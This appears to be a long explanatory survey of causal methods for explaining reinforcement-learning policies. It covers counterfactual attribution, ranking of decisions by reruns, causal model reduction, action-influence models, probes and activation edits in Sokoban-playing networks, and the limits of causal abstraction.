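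When the gripper closed on the lever, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall. The researchers found this curious, since grasping the lever requires knowing where it is, and suggested that the method had credited inputs higher in the order instead. The method should do this if the lever's angle can already be inferred from the arm's position. A low causal score is therefore not evidence that the policy could do without an input.

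### When either cause would have been enough

A robot has two obstacle sensors and brakes if either reports an obstacle. When both report one, silencing either sensor alone doesn't stop the robot from braking, because the other still reports the obstacle. Testing one sensor at a time would therefore suggest that neither report mattered, although the robot would not have braked if both sensors had been silenced.

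The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with this by letting the tester change other variables first. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted setting of those variables. If the right sensor is silenced, whether the robot brakes depends on the left sensor's report, so that report is a cause. The same argument applies to the right sensor. Halpern later proposed a stricter version in which the tester may only hold other variables at their actual values. Under that version, neither report is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of the cause.

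The stricter version gives a clear answer when the second sensor is a backup that switches on only if the main one is silent. Silencing only the main sensor doesn't stop the robot from braking, because the backup takes over. But if the tester also keeps the backup off, as it actually was, the robot drives on, so the main sensor's report caused the braking.

Shapley values also give credit to redundant causes, but they cannot tell them apart from causes that are both necessary. With a baseline in which both sensors are silent, two opposite rules produce the same scores:

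| Rule | One sensor silenced | Both silenced | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports | brakes | drives on | 0.5 |
| Brake only if both sensors report | drives on | drives on | 0.5 |

An engineer can distinguish the two rules by silencing the sensors separately and together. Knowing which inputs to combine is difficult. A policy with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, which is few enough to test, but larger combinations soon become too numerous.

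### When chance played a part

Data cannot settle some counterfactual questions. Suppose a robot's policy acts partly at random, braking for 90 per cent of obstacles at 2 metres and 60 per cent at 4 metres. If the robot once failed to brake for an obstacle at 2 metres, data cannot show whether it would have braked on that occasion had the obstacle been at 4 metres.

Suppose a robot brakes 90 per cent of the time at 2 metres and 60 per cent of the time at 4 metres. On one occasion it fails to brake at 2 metres, and we want to know whether it would have braked at 4. In one model, the robot's caution varies from moment to moment, and whenever it is cautious enough to brake at 4 metres it would also brake at 2, so the answer is certainly no. In another model, the robot would brake at 4 metres whenever it fails to brake at 2, so the answer is certainly yes. No experiment can distinguish the two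 models, because both predict the same braking rates and nobody can observe the same moment at both distances. The models differ much less if the robot did brake at 2 metres. Any model that fits the data then gives a probability between 56 and 67 per cent that it would also have braked at 4.

In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag drew attention to this problem for outcomes that fall into categories, and proposed a rule for choosing among the models. The counterfactual outcome should differ from the observed one only if the change made the alternative more likely relative to the observed outcome. Moving the obstacle to 4 metres makes braking less likely, so under this rule the robot still would not have braked. The rule is a plausible assumption, but the data cannot confirm it.

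The additive-noise assumption of Wang and colleagues also selects one model, and it can turn an uncertain answer into a certain one. If the lamp fails one time in a hundred, an additive model would learn that lamp = 0.99 × obstacle + U. In an empty aisle with a dark lamp, U is 0. The model predicts that an obstacle would have raised the lamp input to 0.99 and the brake score to 4.97, so the robot would certainly have braked, but the correct probability is 99 per cent. For the accident with the broken lamp, U is −0.99, and the model predicts that the lamp input would have been −0.99 without the obstacle, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues note that their method can average over several possible noise values, but this still requires a model that assigns them the right probabilities.

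Developers can avoid part of the problem by logging the random numbers that the policy uses to choose its actions. A rerun with the same numbers has a definite result. That result may still be somewhat arbitrary, because with three or more actions it can depend on the order in which the program lists them. Logging also does not capture chance events in the world, such as whether a pedestrian would have stepped back.

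### A wrong graph and a confident answer

The main objection to all causal methods is that they depend on a graph that may be wrong, and nothing in the output shows it. The braking robot's scores change completely with the assumed relation between obstacle and lamp:

| Assumed relation | Obstacle | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle lights the lamp | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| The lamp brings about the obstacle | 0.5 | 2 |
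| Something else causes both | 1 | 1.5 |

Each pair adds up to 2.5, as it should, and each graph fits the records perfectly, because obstacle and lamp always appear together. The test with the car has the same weakness, because the distance covered and the distance to go always add up to the length of the route. Wang and colleagues draw the arrow from the distance covered to the distance to go. If the arrow were reversed, the distance covered would have an importance of 0, as in the saliency map. The causal method's apparent advantage in that test therefore comes entirely from the direction of one arrow.

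A graph can also leave out a cause that nobody recorded. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is gravely ill. The records then link the treatment to bad outcomes even if it helps. A model that leaves out what the doctors sensed would predict that the patients would have done better untreated.

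Published comparisons are often too weak to reveal such errors. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a model f to predict the next state in two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and scored each feature by

Iᵢ = E |∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ|

These explanations reportedly varied 82 per cent less between similar states than random attributions, the only baseline, but constant scores would have varied even less. The formula also differentiates the environment model, not the policy. It can correctly identify the pole's angle as important for how the pole moves, but a policy that ignored the angle could receive much the same scores.

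The objection affects some checks more than others. Changing an input and rerunning the policy requires no graph, because the policy determines the result. The graph is needed only to predict what would have happened in the world, and experiments can often test those predictions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues recommend checking a causal model's predictions against interventions that it did not learn from, and reporting a range when the data do not determine a single answer. In the warehouse, someone could switch on the lamp by hand in a minute. If no obstacle appeared, that would rule out the second row of the table, and placing an obstacle in the aisle would then show whether the first or third row is correct.

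## Which decisions caused an episode to succeed or fail?

Knowing what a policy would have done in a different situation doesn't tell us whether the difference would have affected the outcome, because later actions may make up for a bad decision or make it worse. Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor. At each step it halves its distance from the line, then loses points equal to the square of the distance that remains. If someone nudges it so that it ends a step 1 unit from the line, its distances are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and it loses 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33 points in total. If it never corrected its position, it would lose 10 points over ten steps.

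An attribution for the step with the nudge doesn't show how much the nudge worsened the outcome, because it covers only the path from observation to action. That effect depends on how the environment responded and what the policy did next. Adding up the attributions for all the steps doesn't help, since each one still leaves out the path from the action to later states and rewards. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, similarly criticize policy saliency maps for explaining a single decision without its past or future.

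### Replacing decisions

The obvious test is to replace a decision and run the episode again. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, define the causal effect of the action at time t as

C = V(policy's action at t) − average of V(random action at t)

where V is the expected return from the start of the episode when the policy makes all the other decisions. A negative C means that the policy's choice was worse than a random one.

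Take the warehouse robot that turned into a busy aisle and braked half a minute later, after which a cart ran into it from behind. Suppose that reruns from the two recorded moments give these made-up rates of safe arrival:

| Decision | Robot's choice | Alternative | Average of the two | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn into the busy aisle | 60% | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Brake | 30% | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

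The turn made an accident more likely, and the braking made it less likely even though the collision came right after. These reruns start from the recorded situation, as an incident review requires. McNamee and Chockler instead average over whole episodes from the beginning, so their score describes the policy's usual performance rather than a single accident.

Testing each decision separately takes too many runs, so Pouget and colleagues change many decisions in every run. In most of their experiments, they pick about one state in five at random, and in those states the policy repeats its previous action instead of making its own choice. They label each run a success or a failure. For every state, they count how often each result occurred with the policy's own action and with the substitute, then use formulas from software debugging to rank the states from these counts. To test the ranking,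 they build a pruned policy that follows the original in the top-ranked states and repeats its last action everywhere else.

In 17 of 23 Atari games, a pruned policy recovered 90 per cent of the original performance, usually while keeping the original policy's decisions in half of the states or fewer. The important states come up often, though, and in the median of these 17 games the original policy still chose 91 per cent of the actions. In Pong, the original policy had to choose only 42 per cent of the actions when states were ranked by importance, compared with 78 per cent when they were ranked at random. In Seaquest and BattleZone, the importance ranking did no better than a random one by this measure. In the other six games, the pruned policy did not reach 90 per cent, at least partly because the runs had missed too many states.

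McNamee and Chockler tested their causal score on 20 small grid worlds with lava to avoid, and it did about as well as the older ranking by Pouget and colleagues. This isn't surprising, because the older method replaces actions at random, so its counts already come from a randomised experiment. The causal score is easier to interpret because it is in units of reward.

### Nudging every action a little

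A random action may be harmless in a grid world but violent in a robot arm, whose movement also has no obvious decision points. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make small changes to all the actions instead and look for a pattern over the whole episode:

1. They add a small random shift to each action before the machine carries it out. The shifts are about as large as they can be without seriously harming performance.
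2. They run 100 episodes with the same sequence of shifts and fresh chance events, then draw a new sequence. They do this for 100,000 sequences.
3. One learned function, τ, condenses all the states and actions of an episode into a single number Z. Another, ω, condenses the sequence of shifts into a single number J. The outcome Y is the total reward.
4. They adjust both functions until a two-variable model responds to the shifts as the full system did.

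The two-variable model is

Z = W₁ + J, Y = αZ + W₀

where W₁ and W₀ are independent, normally distributed noise and α is the strength of the effect. Suppose α is 3 and a certain sequence of shifts has J = −2. The model then predicts that the sequence lowers the average reward by 6. If the recorded episodes show a fall of only 1, the loss is high and training changes the functions. The shifts may affect Y only through Z, so Z has to account for every change in reward that they produce. Kekić and colleagues call this causal model reduction. It is closely related to causal abstraction, which other researchers apply to the inside of a network.

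The loss compares only means, variances and correlations. A flexible τ could match these even if Z had an odd distribution with many peaks, so an added penalty keeps Z close to a normal distribution. In tests on artificial systems with a known answer, this penalty helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the noise.

A person also has to be able to interpret τ, so for the control tasks Kekić and colleagues make it a sum of terms that each depend on one variable at one time step. The terms for a joint angle, for example, can be plotted as a heatmap with time on one axis and the angle on the other. But such a sum can't represent combinations, such as an early swing that does harm only when the ball is slow.

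### When there is only one summary

If two different summaries fitted equally well, they could blame different decisions. Kekić and colleagues prove that the summary is unique, apart from rescaling Z or adding a constant to it, under these conditions:

- Each state and action variable is a function of its causes plus noise plus the shift, and this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards.
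- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Normally distributed noise qualifies.
- Z has some effect on Y, so α is not 0.
- A summary exists that matches the full system exactly for every possible combination of shifts.

The proof starts from the average reward, which determines the average of Z for each combination of shifts. Averaging over the noise smooths the function that produces Z, and the Fourier condition guarantees that only one function matches the smoothed result.

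The control experiments don't meet the last condition. Kekić and colleagues shifted only the actions and not the states, used a finite number of small shifts, and had no guarantee that an exact summary existed. They conjecture that if the shifts leave part of the range uncovered, infinitely many summaries can reach zero loss before the extra penalty is added. The method recovered the right answer in ten artificial systems built to have one. This supports the theory and the training procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that the heatmaps for a robot are correct.

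### A lopsided pendulum and an early swing

In the pendulum task, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it upright. Kekić and colleagues shifted the first 75 of 200 actions and used the reward from the remaining steps as the outcome. One policy earned more when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The average rewards of the two groups confirmed this bias, which was unexpected because the task is symmetric. An older version of the method with a linear τ missed it.

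For another policy, the summary indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward. The reason was visible in the recorded episodes, where the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction instead of holding it upright, and then took it through a full turn to recover.

The table-tennis policy controls a simulated arm with four joints and artificial muscles. In the summary, high rewards were associated with drawing the arm back before the ball arrived and swinging forward as it came, and low rewards with swinging forward too early. Balls heading for the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced close to the net were also listed as difficult. Kekić and colleagues checked this against 400 missed balls. More of them had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner.

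Only some of these findings are about decisions. The pendulum's starting position and the ball's path are circumstances, which an auditor would want to know about but can't attribute to any action. The early swing is a decision, but the evidence about it is weaker. A difficult ball could both trigger an early swing and lower the reward, so the missed balls don't show whether the timing itself did harm. Delaying the swing on purpose for the same balls would test this directly, but Kekić and colleagues don't report such a test.

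A summary with one cause can also hide others. For example, a delivery robot might lose points by taking long routes and, once in 1,000 episodes, crash because it brakes late. The crashes would hardly affect the averages that the loss compares, so the heatmaps might show only the long routes. The earlier linear method allows several causes. Kekić and colleagues say the nonlinear method could too, if it had a further penalty to keep the causes distinct.

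### Explaining an action by its goal

Other causal methods trace the effects of an action forward to the rewards it should bring. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, called an action-influence model. A person first draws a graph of how the variables affect one another and labels each arrow with an action. In the graph for the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots leads to a larger army, which leads to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. Regression on the agent's recorded experience then gives the equations that relate the variables.

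Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the final rewards and compares the two chains. The agent has one supply depot, and the model would favour a barracks if the agent had three, so the answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings. The program leaves out the middle of a long chain to keep the answer short.

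To test the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action, choosing the action whose equation forecast the largest change. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 per cent for a walking robot with continuous actions. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) names poor prediction accuracy as the method's main problem.

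A more basic problem is that this procedure never examines the policy. It uses the graph to find what an action is good for, then assumes that the policy chose the action for that purpose. If the agent had learned to build depots in response to a spurious cue, the explanation would still give the goal as the reason. The procedure also doesn't check whether the expected reward followed in the episode.

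The explanations helped people predict what the agent would do. In a study with 120 participants, those who saw the explanations scored 10.9 out of 16, compared with 8.5 for those who saw only the game. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. The effect on trust was not significant.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that an action-influence model amounts to a separate causal model for each action. According to Saulières, work from 2023 removed the need for a hand-drawn graph and extended the approach to continuous actions.

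### Causes inside a planner

Some agents calculate their actions from an explicit model of the world, which lists the possible states, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) treat this calculation as a causal system. They change a reward, a probability or a feature of the current state, and check whether the agent would choose the same action.

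The MeanRESP algorithm builds on a measure called responsibility, which is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other things one has to change before the choice depends on the thing in question. Unlike Shapley values, responsibility differs between the two braking rules for a robot with two obstacle sensors. When both sensors report an obstacle, each has a responsibility of ½ if either report is enough to make the robot brake, and 1 if the robot needs both. MeanRESP averages scores of this kind over many possible changes.

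One example exposes a badly chosen reward. A robot can turn towards several goals or stop at a repair station. When the robot loses a point for each repair, the rewards at two of the goals cause it to turn left. If it instead gains two points for each repair, only one of those rewards still matters, because the robot plans to keep going back for repairs.

Checking every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, so MeanRESP can check a sample of them instead. Nashed and colleagues prove that sampling never reports a false cause, by their definition of a cause. They also prove that the probability of missing a true cause with responsibility score ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is less than 1 per cent when ρ = 0.01 and n = 500.

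About 200 people ranked explanations of short driving clips and preferred the causal ones to those from older methods that used the same type of information. The rankings measure how helpful the explanations seemed, not whether they were correct. Nashed and colleagues say their framework can explain why the agent chose an action, but not why the action had a particular outcome. A neural network policy usually has no readable list of rewards and probabilities, so only its inputs can be changed.

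### Audits and incident reviews

The methods differ greatly in what they require:

| Method | Needed in advance | Runs or data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues | A substitute action, a definition of success, often a way to group similar states | 5,000 runs for the simpler tasks; 500 or 1,000 per Atari game (the paper gives both) | Pruned policies in 25 environments |
| McNamee and Chockler | A reward and a random substitute action | Number of runs not reported | Pruned policies in 20 grid worlds |
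| Kekić and colleagues | Numerical state variables, continuous actions, episodes of fixed length | 10 million episodes per policy | Ten artificial systems, a pendulum, simulated table tennis |
| Madumal and colleagues | A causal graph | Records from the agent's training | Prediction in six domains, 120 people |
| Nashed and colleagues | The planner's own model, or only the inputs of a neural network | No episodes; up to 5,000 sampled changes per decision in one test | Comparison with exact answers, two studies of about 200 people |

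The 10 million pendulum episodes contain 2 billion steps, while training the policy took 1 million steps. This is feasible in a simulator, where it takes about 150 processor-hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. A real arm that received a ball every ten seconds would need more than three years, and the shifts might damage it. Smaller shifts would be safer but would reveal less. For example, a slight change to a car's steering can't show what would have happened if the car had taken a different exit.

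An auditor with a good simulator can accept these drawbacks, and the summary by Kekić and colleagues suits an audit because it describes the policy's behaviour over many episodes. After an incident, investigators can use the summary to identify decisions that may have caused it, but they still have to rerun the recorded situation with a different decision. If they find that an early swing lost the point, they still don't know why the policy swung early. It may have reacted to the wrong cue or never learned to wait. They can then test that one decision by changing its inputs.

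A live monitor has to work before the outcome is known, and replacing actions at random on a working machine could cause the failure the monitor is supposed to prevent. Some of the results might still be useful while the policy runs. Z is a sum over time steps, so a monitor could keep a running total and raise an alarm when it falls too low. Kekić and colleagues didn't test this alarm, and it would have to outperform simpler ones, such as those based on disagreement between networks. A ranking from an earlier audit could also be used to choose which states the monitor checks most carefully.

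## Can intervening inside the network reveal the process behind an action?

The warehouse robot that adds up its brake score and the one that looks the score up in a stored list respond identically to every input. To find out which process led to a braking decision, someone has to examine the controller's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between observation and action.

### Reading, editing and swapping activations

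A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from these activations. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. It then picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept.

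A network may not use the information that a probe reads from it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. A probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron has no outgoing connections and so cannot affect the model's output.

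Researchers therefore change the activations and observe what the network does. They can add a probe's weights wₖ to the activations, which makes the internal state look more like answer k. They can also run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. Sutter and colleagues give the example of 27 + 64 = 91, which requires carrying a one, and 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If some part of a language model's activations holds the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81.

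Copying can also distinguish the two robots. Suppose the first scene has an obstacle and a dark lamp, which scores 2, and the second has a lit lamp and no obstacle, which scores 3. In the adding robot, copying the lamp's term from the second scene into the first gives 2 + 3 = 5. The other robot turns its two inputs into a row number and looks up the score in that row. The row number is the only value that can be copied, and copying it gives 3.

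### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can learn to plan in this game without a world model, a built-in component that predicts how the game responds to each move. They studied a design called DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board and carries them over to the next move.

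Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square. The first is whether the agent will later step onto the square, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes to predict these facts from the network's activations, using the agent's later moves as labels. A probe for one square reads only that square's 32 activations and has 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict the moves.

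The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. The board stayed the same during those steps, but the network ran 15 more rounds of computation, and the decoded plans increasingly matched the agent's later moves.

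To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. At every step they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, each set made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size:

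| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe (%) | Agent's route: random (%) | Box's route: probe (%) | Box's route: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Each figure is an average over five probes. The random results for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked most of the time and others hardly ever. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to stop the agent from taking it. The box routes therefore provide both the strongest evidence that the content of the edit matters, in layer 3, and the weakest, in layer 1.

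The training history supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. A copy reliably solved more levels when given extra time to compute only if the probes could read its plans well.

A heatmap of the board could not have revealed these plans. A heatmap for "left" shows which squares contributed to that move, but an agent that steps left may be heading for any of several boxes. The plan specifies the box, its route and its target long before the agent gets there. The plan also changed during the thinking steps while the picture stayed the same, so the picture alone does not determine it. One could compute a heatmap for a probe's output instead of the next move, but only after finding the probe.

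### Harder levels and a more exact edit

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, worked on the same design at the same time, with a network of 1.29 million parameters. They objected that Bush and colleagues had tested their edits on simple handmade levels, most of which require little long-term planning, and that the edits were imprecise. Adding the weights p of a probe raises its score by the same amount everywhere, whatever the score was before. They replaced this with the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α:

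h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose that ‖p‖² is 25 and α is 30. If the score for "up" is −40 on one square and 10 on another, simply adding p to each raises the scores to −15 and 35, and a different direction may still score higher on the first square. The new edit adds 2.8 times p to the first square and 0.8 times p to the second, so both scores reach 30. It also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

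On the hardest standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The first measure is the F1 score. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the available alternatives worked without obviously trapping a box:

| What the probe reads | F1 (%) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
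|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the probe for the agent's direction, and editing with either has little effect. This would be expected if the network contained the information but acted on something else, mainly the planned routes of the boxes. However, the failed edits are weak evidence of that, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood, leaving the old plan in the other squares. That may also be why their agent edits did so much worse than those of Bush and colleagues, who changed the whole short route. When the edits stopped, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

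The box probe could predict moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. It also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave it more time to compute. The plan decoded at the start of a circle had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matched moments in other episodes, and it then improved faster than usual.

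Two interventions supported this explanation. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. Replacing a circle with the same number of waiting steps left the agent's subsequent path unchanged for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of levels. The agent walked in circles because training had rewarded a delay, not because of anything about a particular square on the board.

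### How the network builds its plan

A probe shows what the plan is but not how the network arrives at it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for each square. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels are "path channels", most of which stand for a single direction. If the channel for "right" is strongly active on a square, a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

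The plan takes shape in stages:

1. The first weights that process the picture activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, the plan-extension kernels, copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones copy it round a corner, so the network prefers to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
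4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two equally good routes stayed active together instead of one replacing the other. They also multiplied the plan-extension kernels by 1.4, and a network trained on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level.

This account explains why the agent prefers short routes. Training penalized it 0.1 points per step, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Citing only the penalty would correctly explain why the agent learned this preference but misdescribe how it chooses a route.

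They tested the channel labels by erasing what each channel remembered from the previous step. Erasing this memory in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, which worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for box movement and 53.2 per cent for agent movement.

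Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from these figures that the earlier probes had found a predictive rather than causal representation, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The comparison supports this conclusion much more strongly for the agent, where the best-case probe score was 20.7 per cent, than for the boxes, where it was 82.5 per cent. The probe scores also came from the hardest levels, while the 2025 tests used medium levels unless stated otherwise.

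The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear meaning. The detailed analysis covers one network, but an automatic labelling method found the same main parts in four others.

### The standard of causal abstraction

"The network plans by extending routes from both ends" is a claim that a complicated system carries out a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a general standard for such claims, which covers activation swapping, steering and several other methods. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write its core condition as

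τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the proposed algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The condition holds if changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm. In the addition example, changing the carry in the algorithm turns 91 into 81, so the corresponding swap in the network must also turn 91 into 81. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

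Editing or swapping an internal state is a stricter test than reading a concept with a probe. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something during a task. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Probing tests the first condition, and editing or swapping tests the second.

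One example is a task used with children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found this algorithm in a trained network, but not in any set of individual neurons. They first had to rotate the space of activations, so that each new variable was a mixture of many neurons. The result of a test can therefore depend on which mappings the tester allows between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations.

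### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In it they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour without error when everything else is removed. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

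Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it helps an investigator less, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may give different ones for the next case. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would settle which explanation is correct.

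*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a case like the robot that brakes if either of its two sensors reports an obstacle. A network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping either node alone reproduces the behaviour. Both of these one-node circuits are as small as possible, but each omits part of how the network works. Intervening on single nodes shows this. With an input of 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, which rules out the circuit that contains only A. The same test on B rules out the other, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from testing too little, and more interventions can reduce it.

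### When almost any algorithm fits

A more serious objection is that the translation can make a robot pass the swapping test. The robot with the stored list failed because it had only a row number to copy. Suppose the tester may translate the row number into a pair of values, one for the obstacle and one for the lamp. If the tester copies the lamp's value and translates the pair back into a row number, the robot uses the row for "obstacle near, lamp lit", which contains a 5. The robot now passes as an adding machine because of the translation, although it adds nothing.

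Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If translations can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output can still be reached from every layer.
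- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

In their experiments, the network did not even have to solve the task for an algorithm to fit it. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. With a flexible translation, an algorithm for this task fitted language models with random, untrained weights in 100 per cent of swaps.

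Part of the reply comes from the same paper. Its proof shows that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. A translation trained on one set of names failed when tested on another. A tester can therefore require a translation to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. This fits Geiger, Harding and Icard's argument that such questions belong with generalisation and prediction. Ordinary unseen examples are not a strict enough test, since the flexible translations did well on those.

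The other reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the 2025 experiments, linear translations fit almost perfectly only after the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

Linear translations can also mislead. In their 2026 study, Sutter and colleagues made up a rule that English does not have, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a linear translation under which a language model appeared to follow this rule. The translation connected a direction in the activations that separates "man" from "woman" with another that makes the next verb more likely to be plural. There is no reason to expect the model to connect these directions in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

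Their second case is harder to dismiss because the explanation was plausible. One hypothesis in a standard benchmark is that models use a carry to add two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but a slightly more flexible linear translation located it in two dimensions of the activations. Copying values into those dimensions changed the answers as the algorithm predicts. But removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model can evidently add without them. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed one, so this is strong evidence against the explanation but not proof.

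The evidence for the Sokoban path channels is stronger on this point. Editing them changes the agent's moves, and erasing their memory ruins its play. Neither result would have been enough alone, since the carry dimensions also passed the editing test. The weights that build the plan provide further evidence by showing how information travels from the picture of the board to the path channels and then to the action.

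### Circuits in language models

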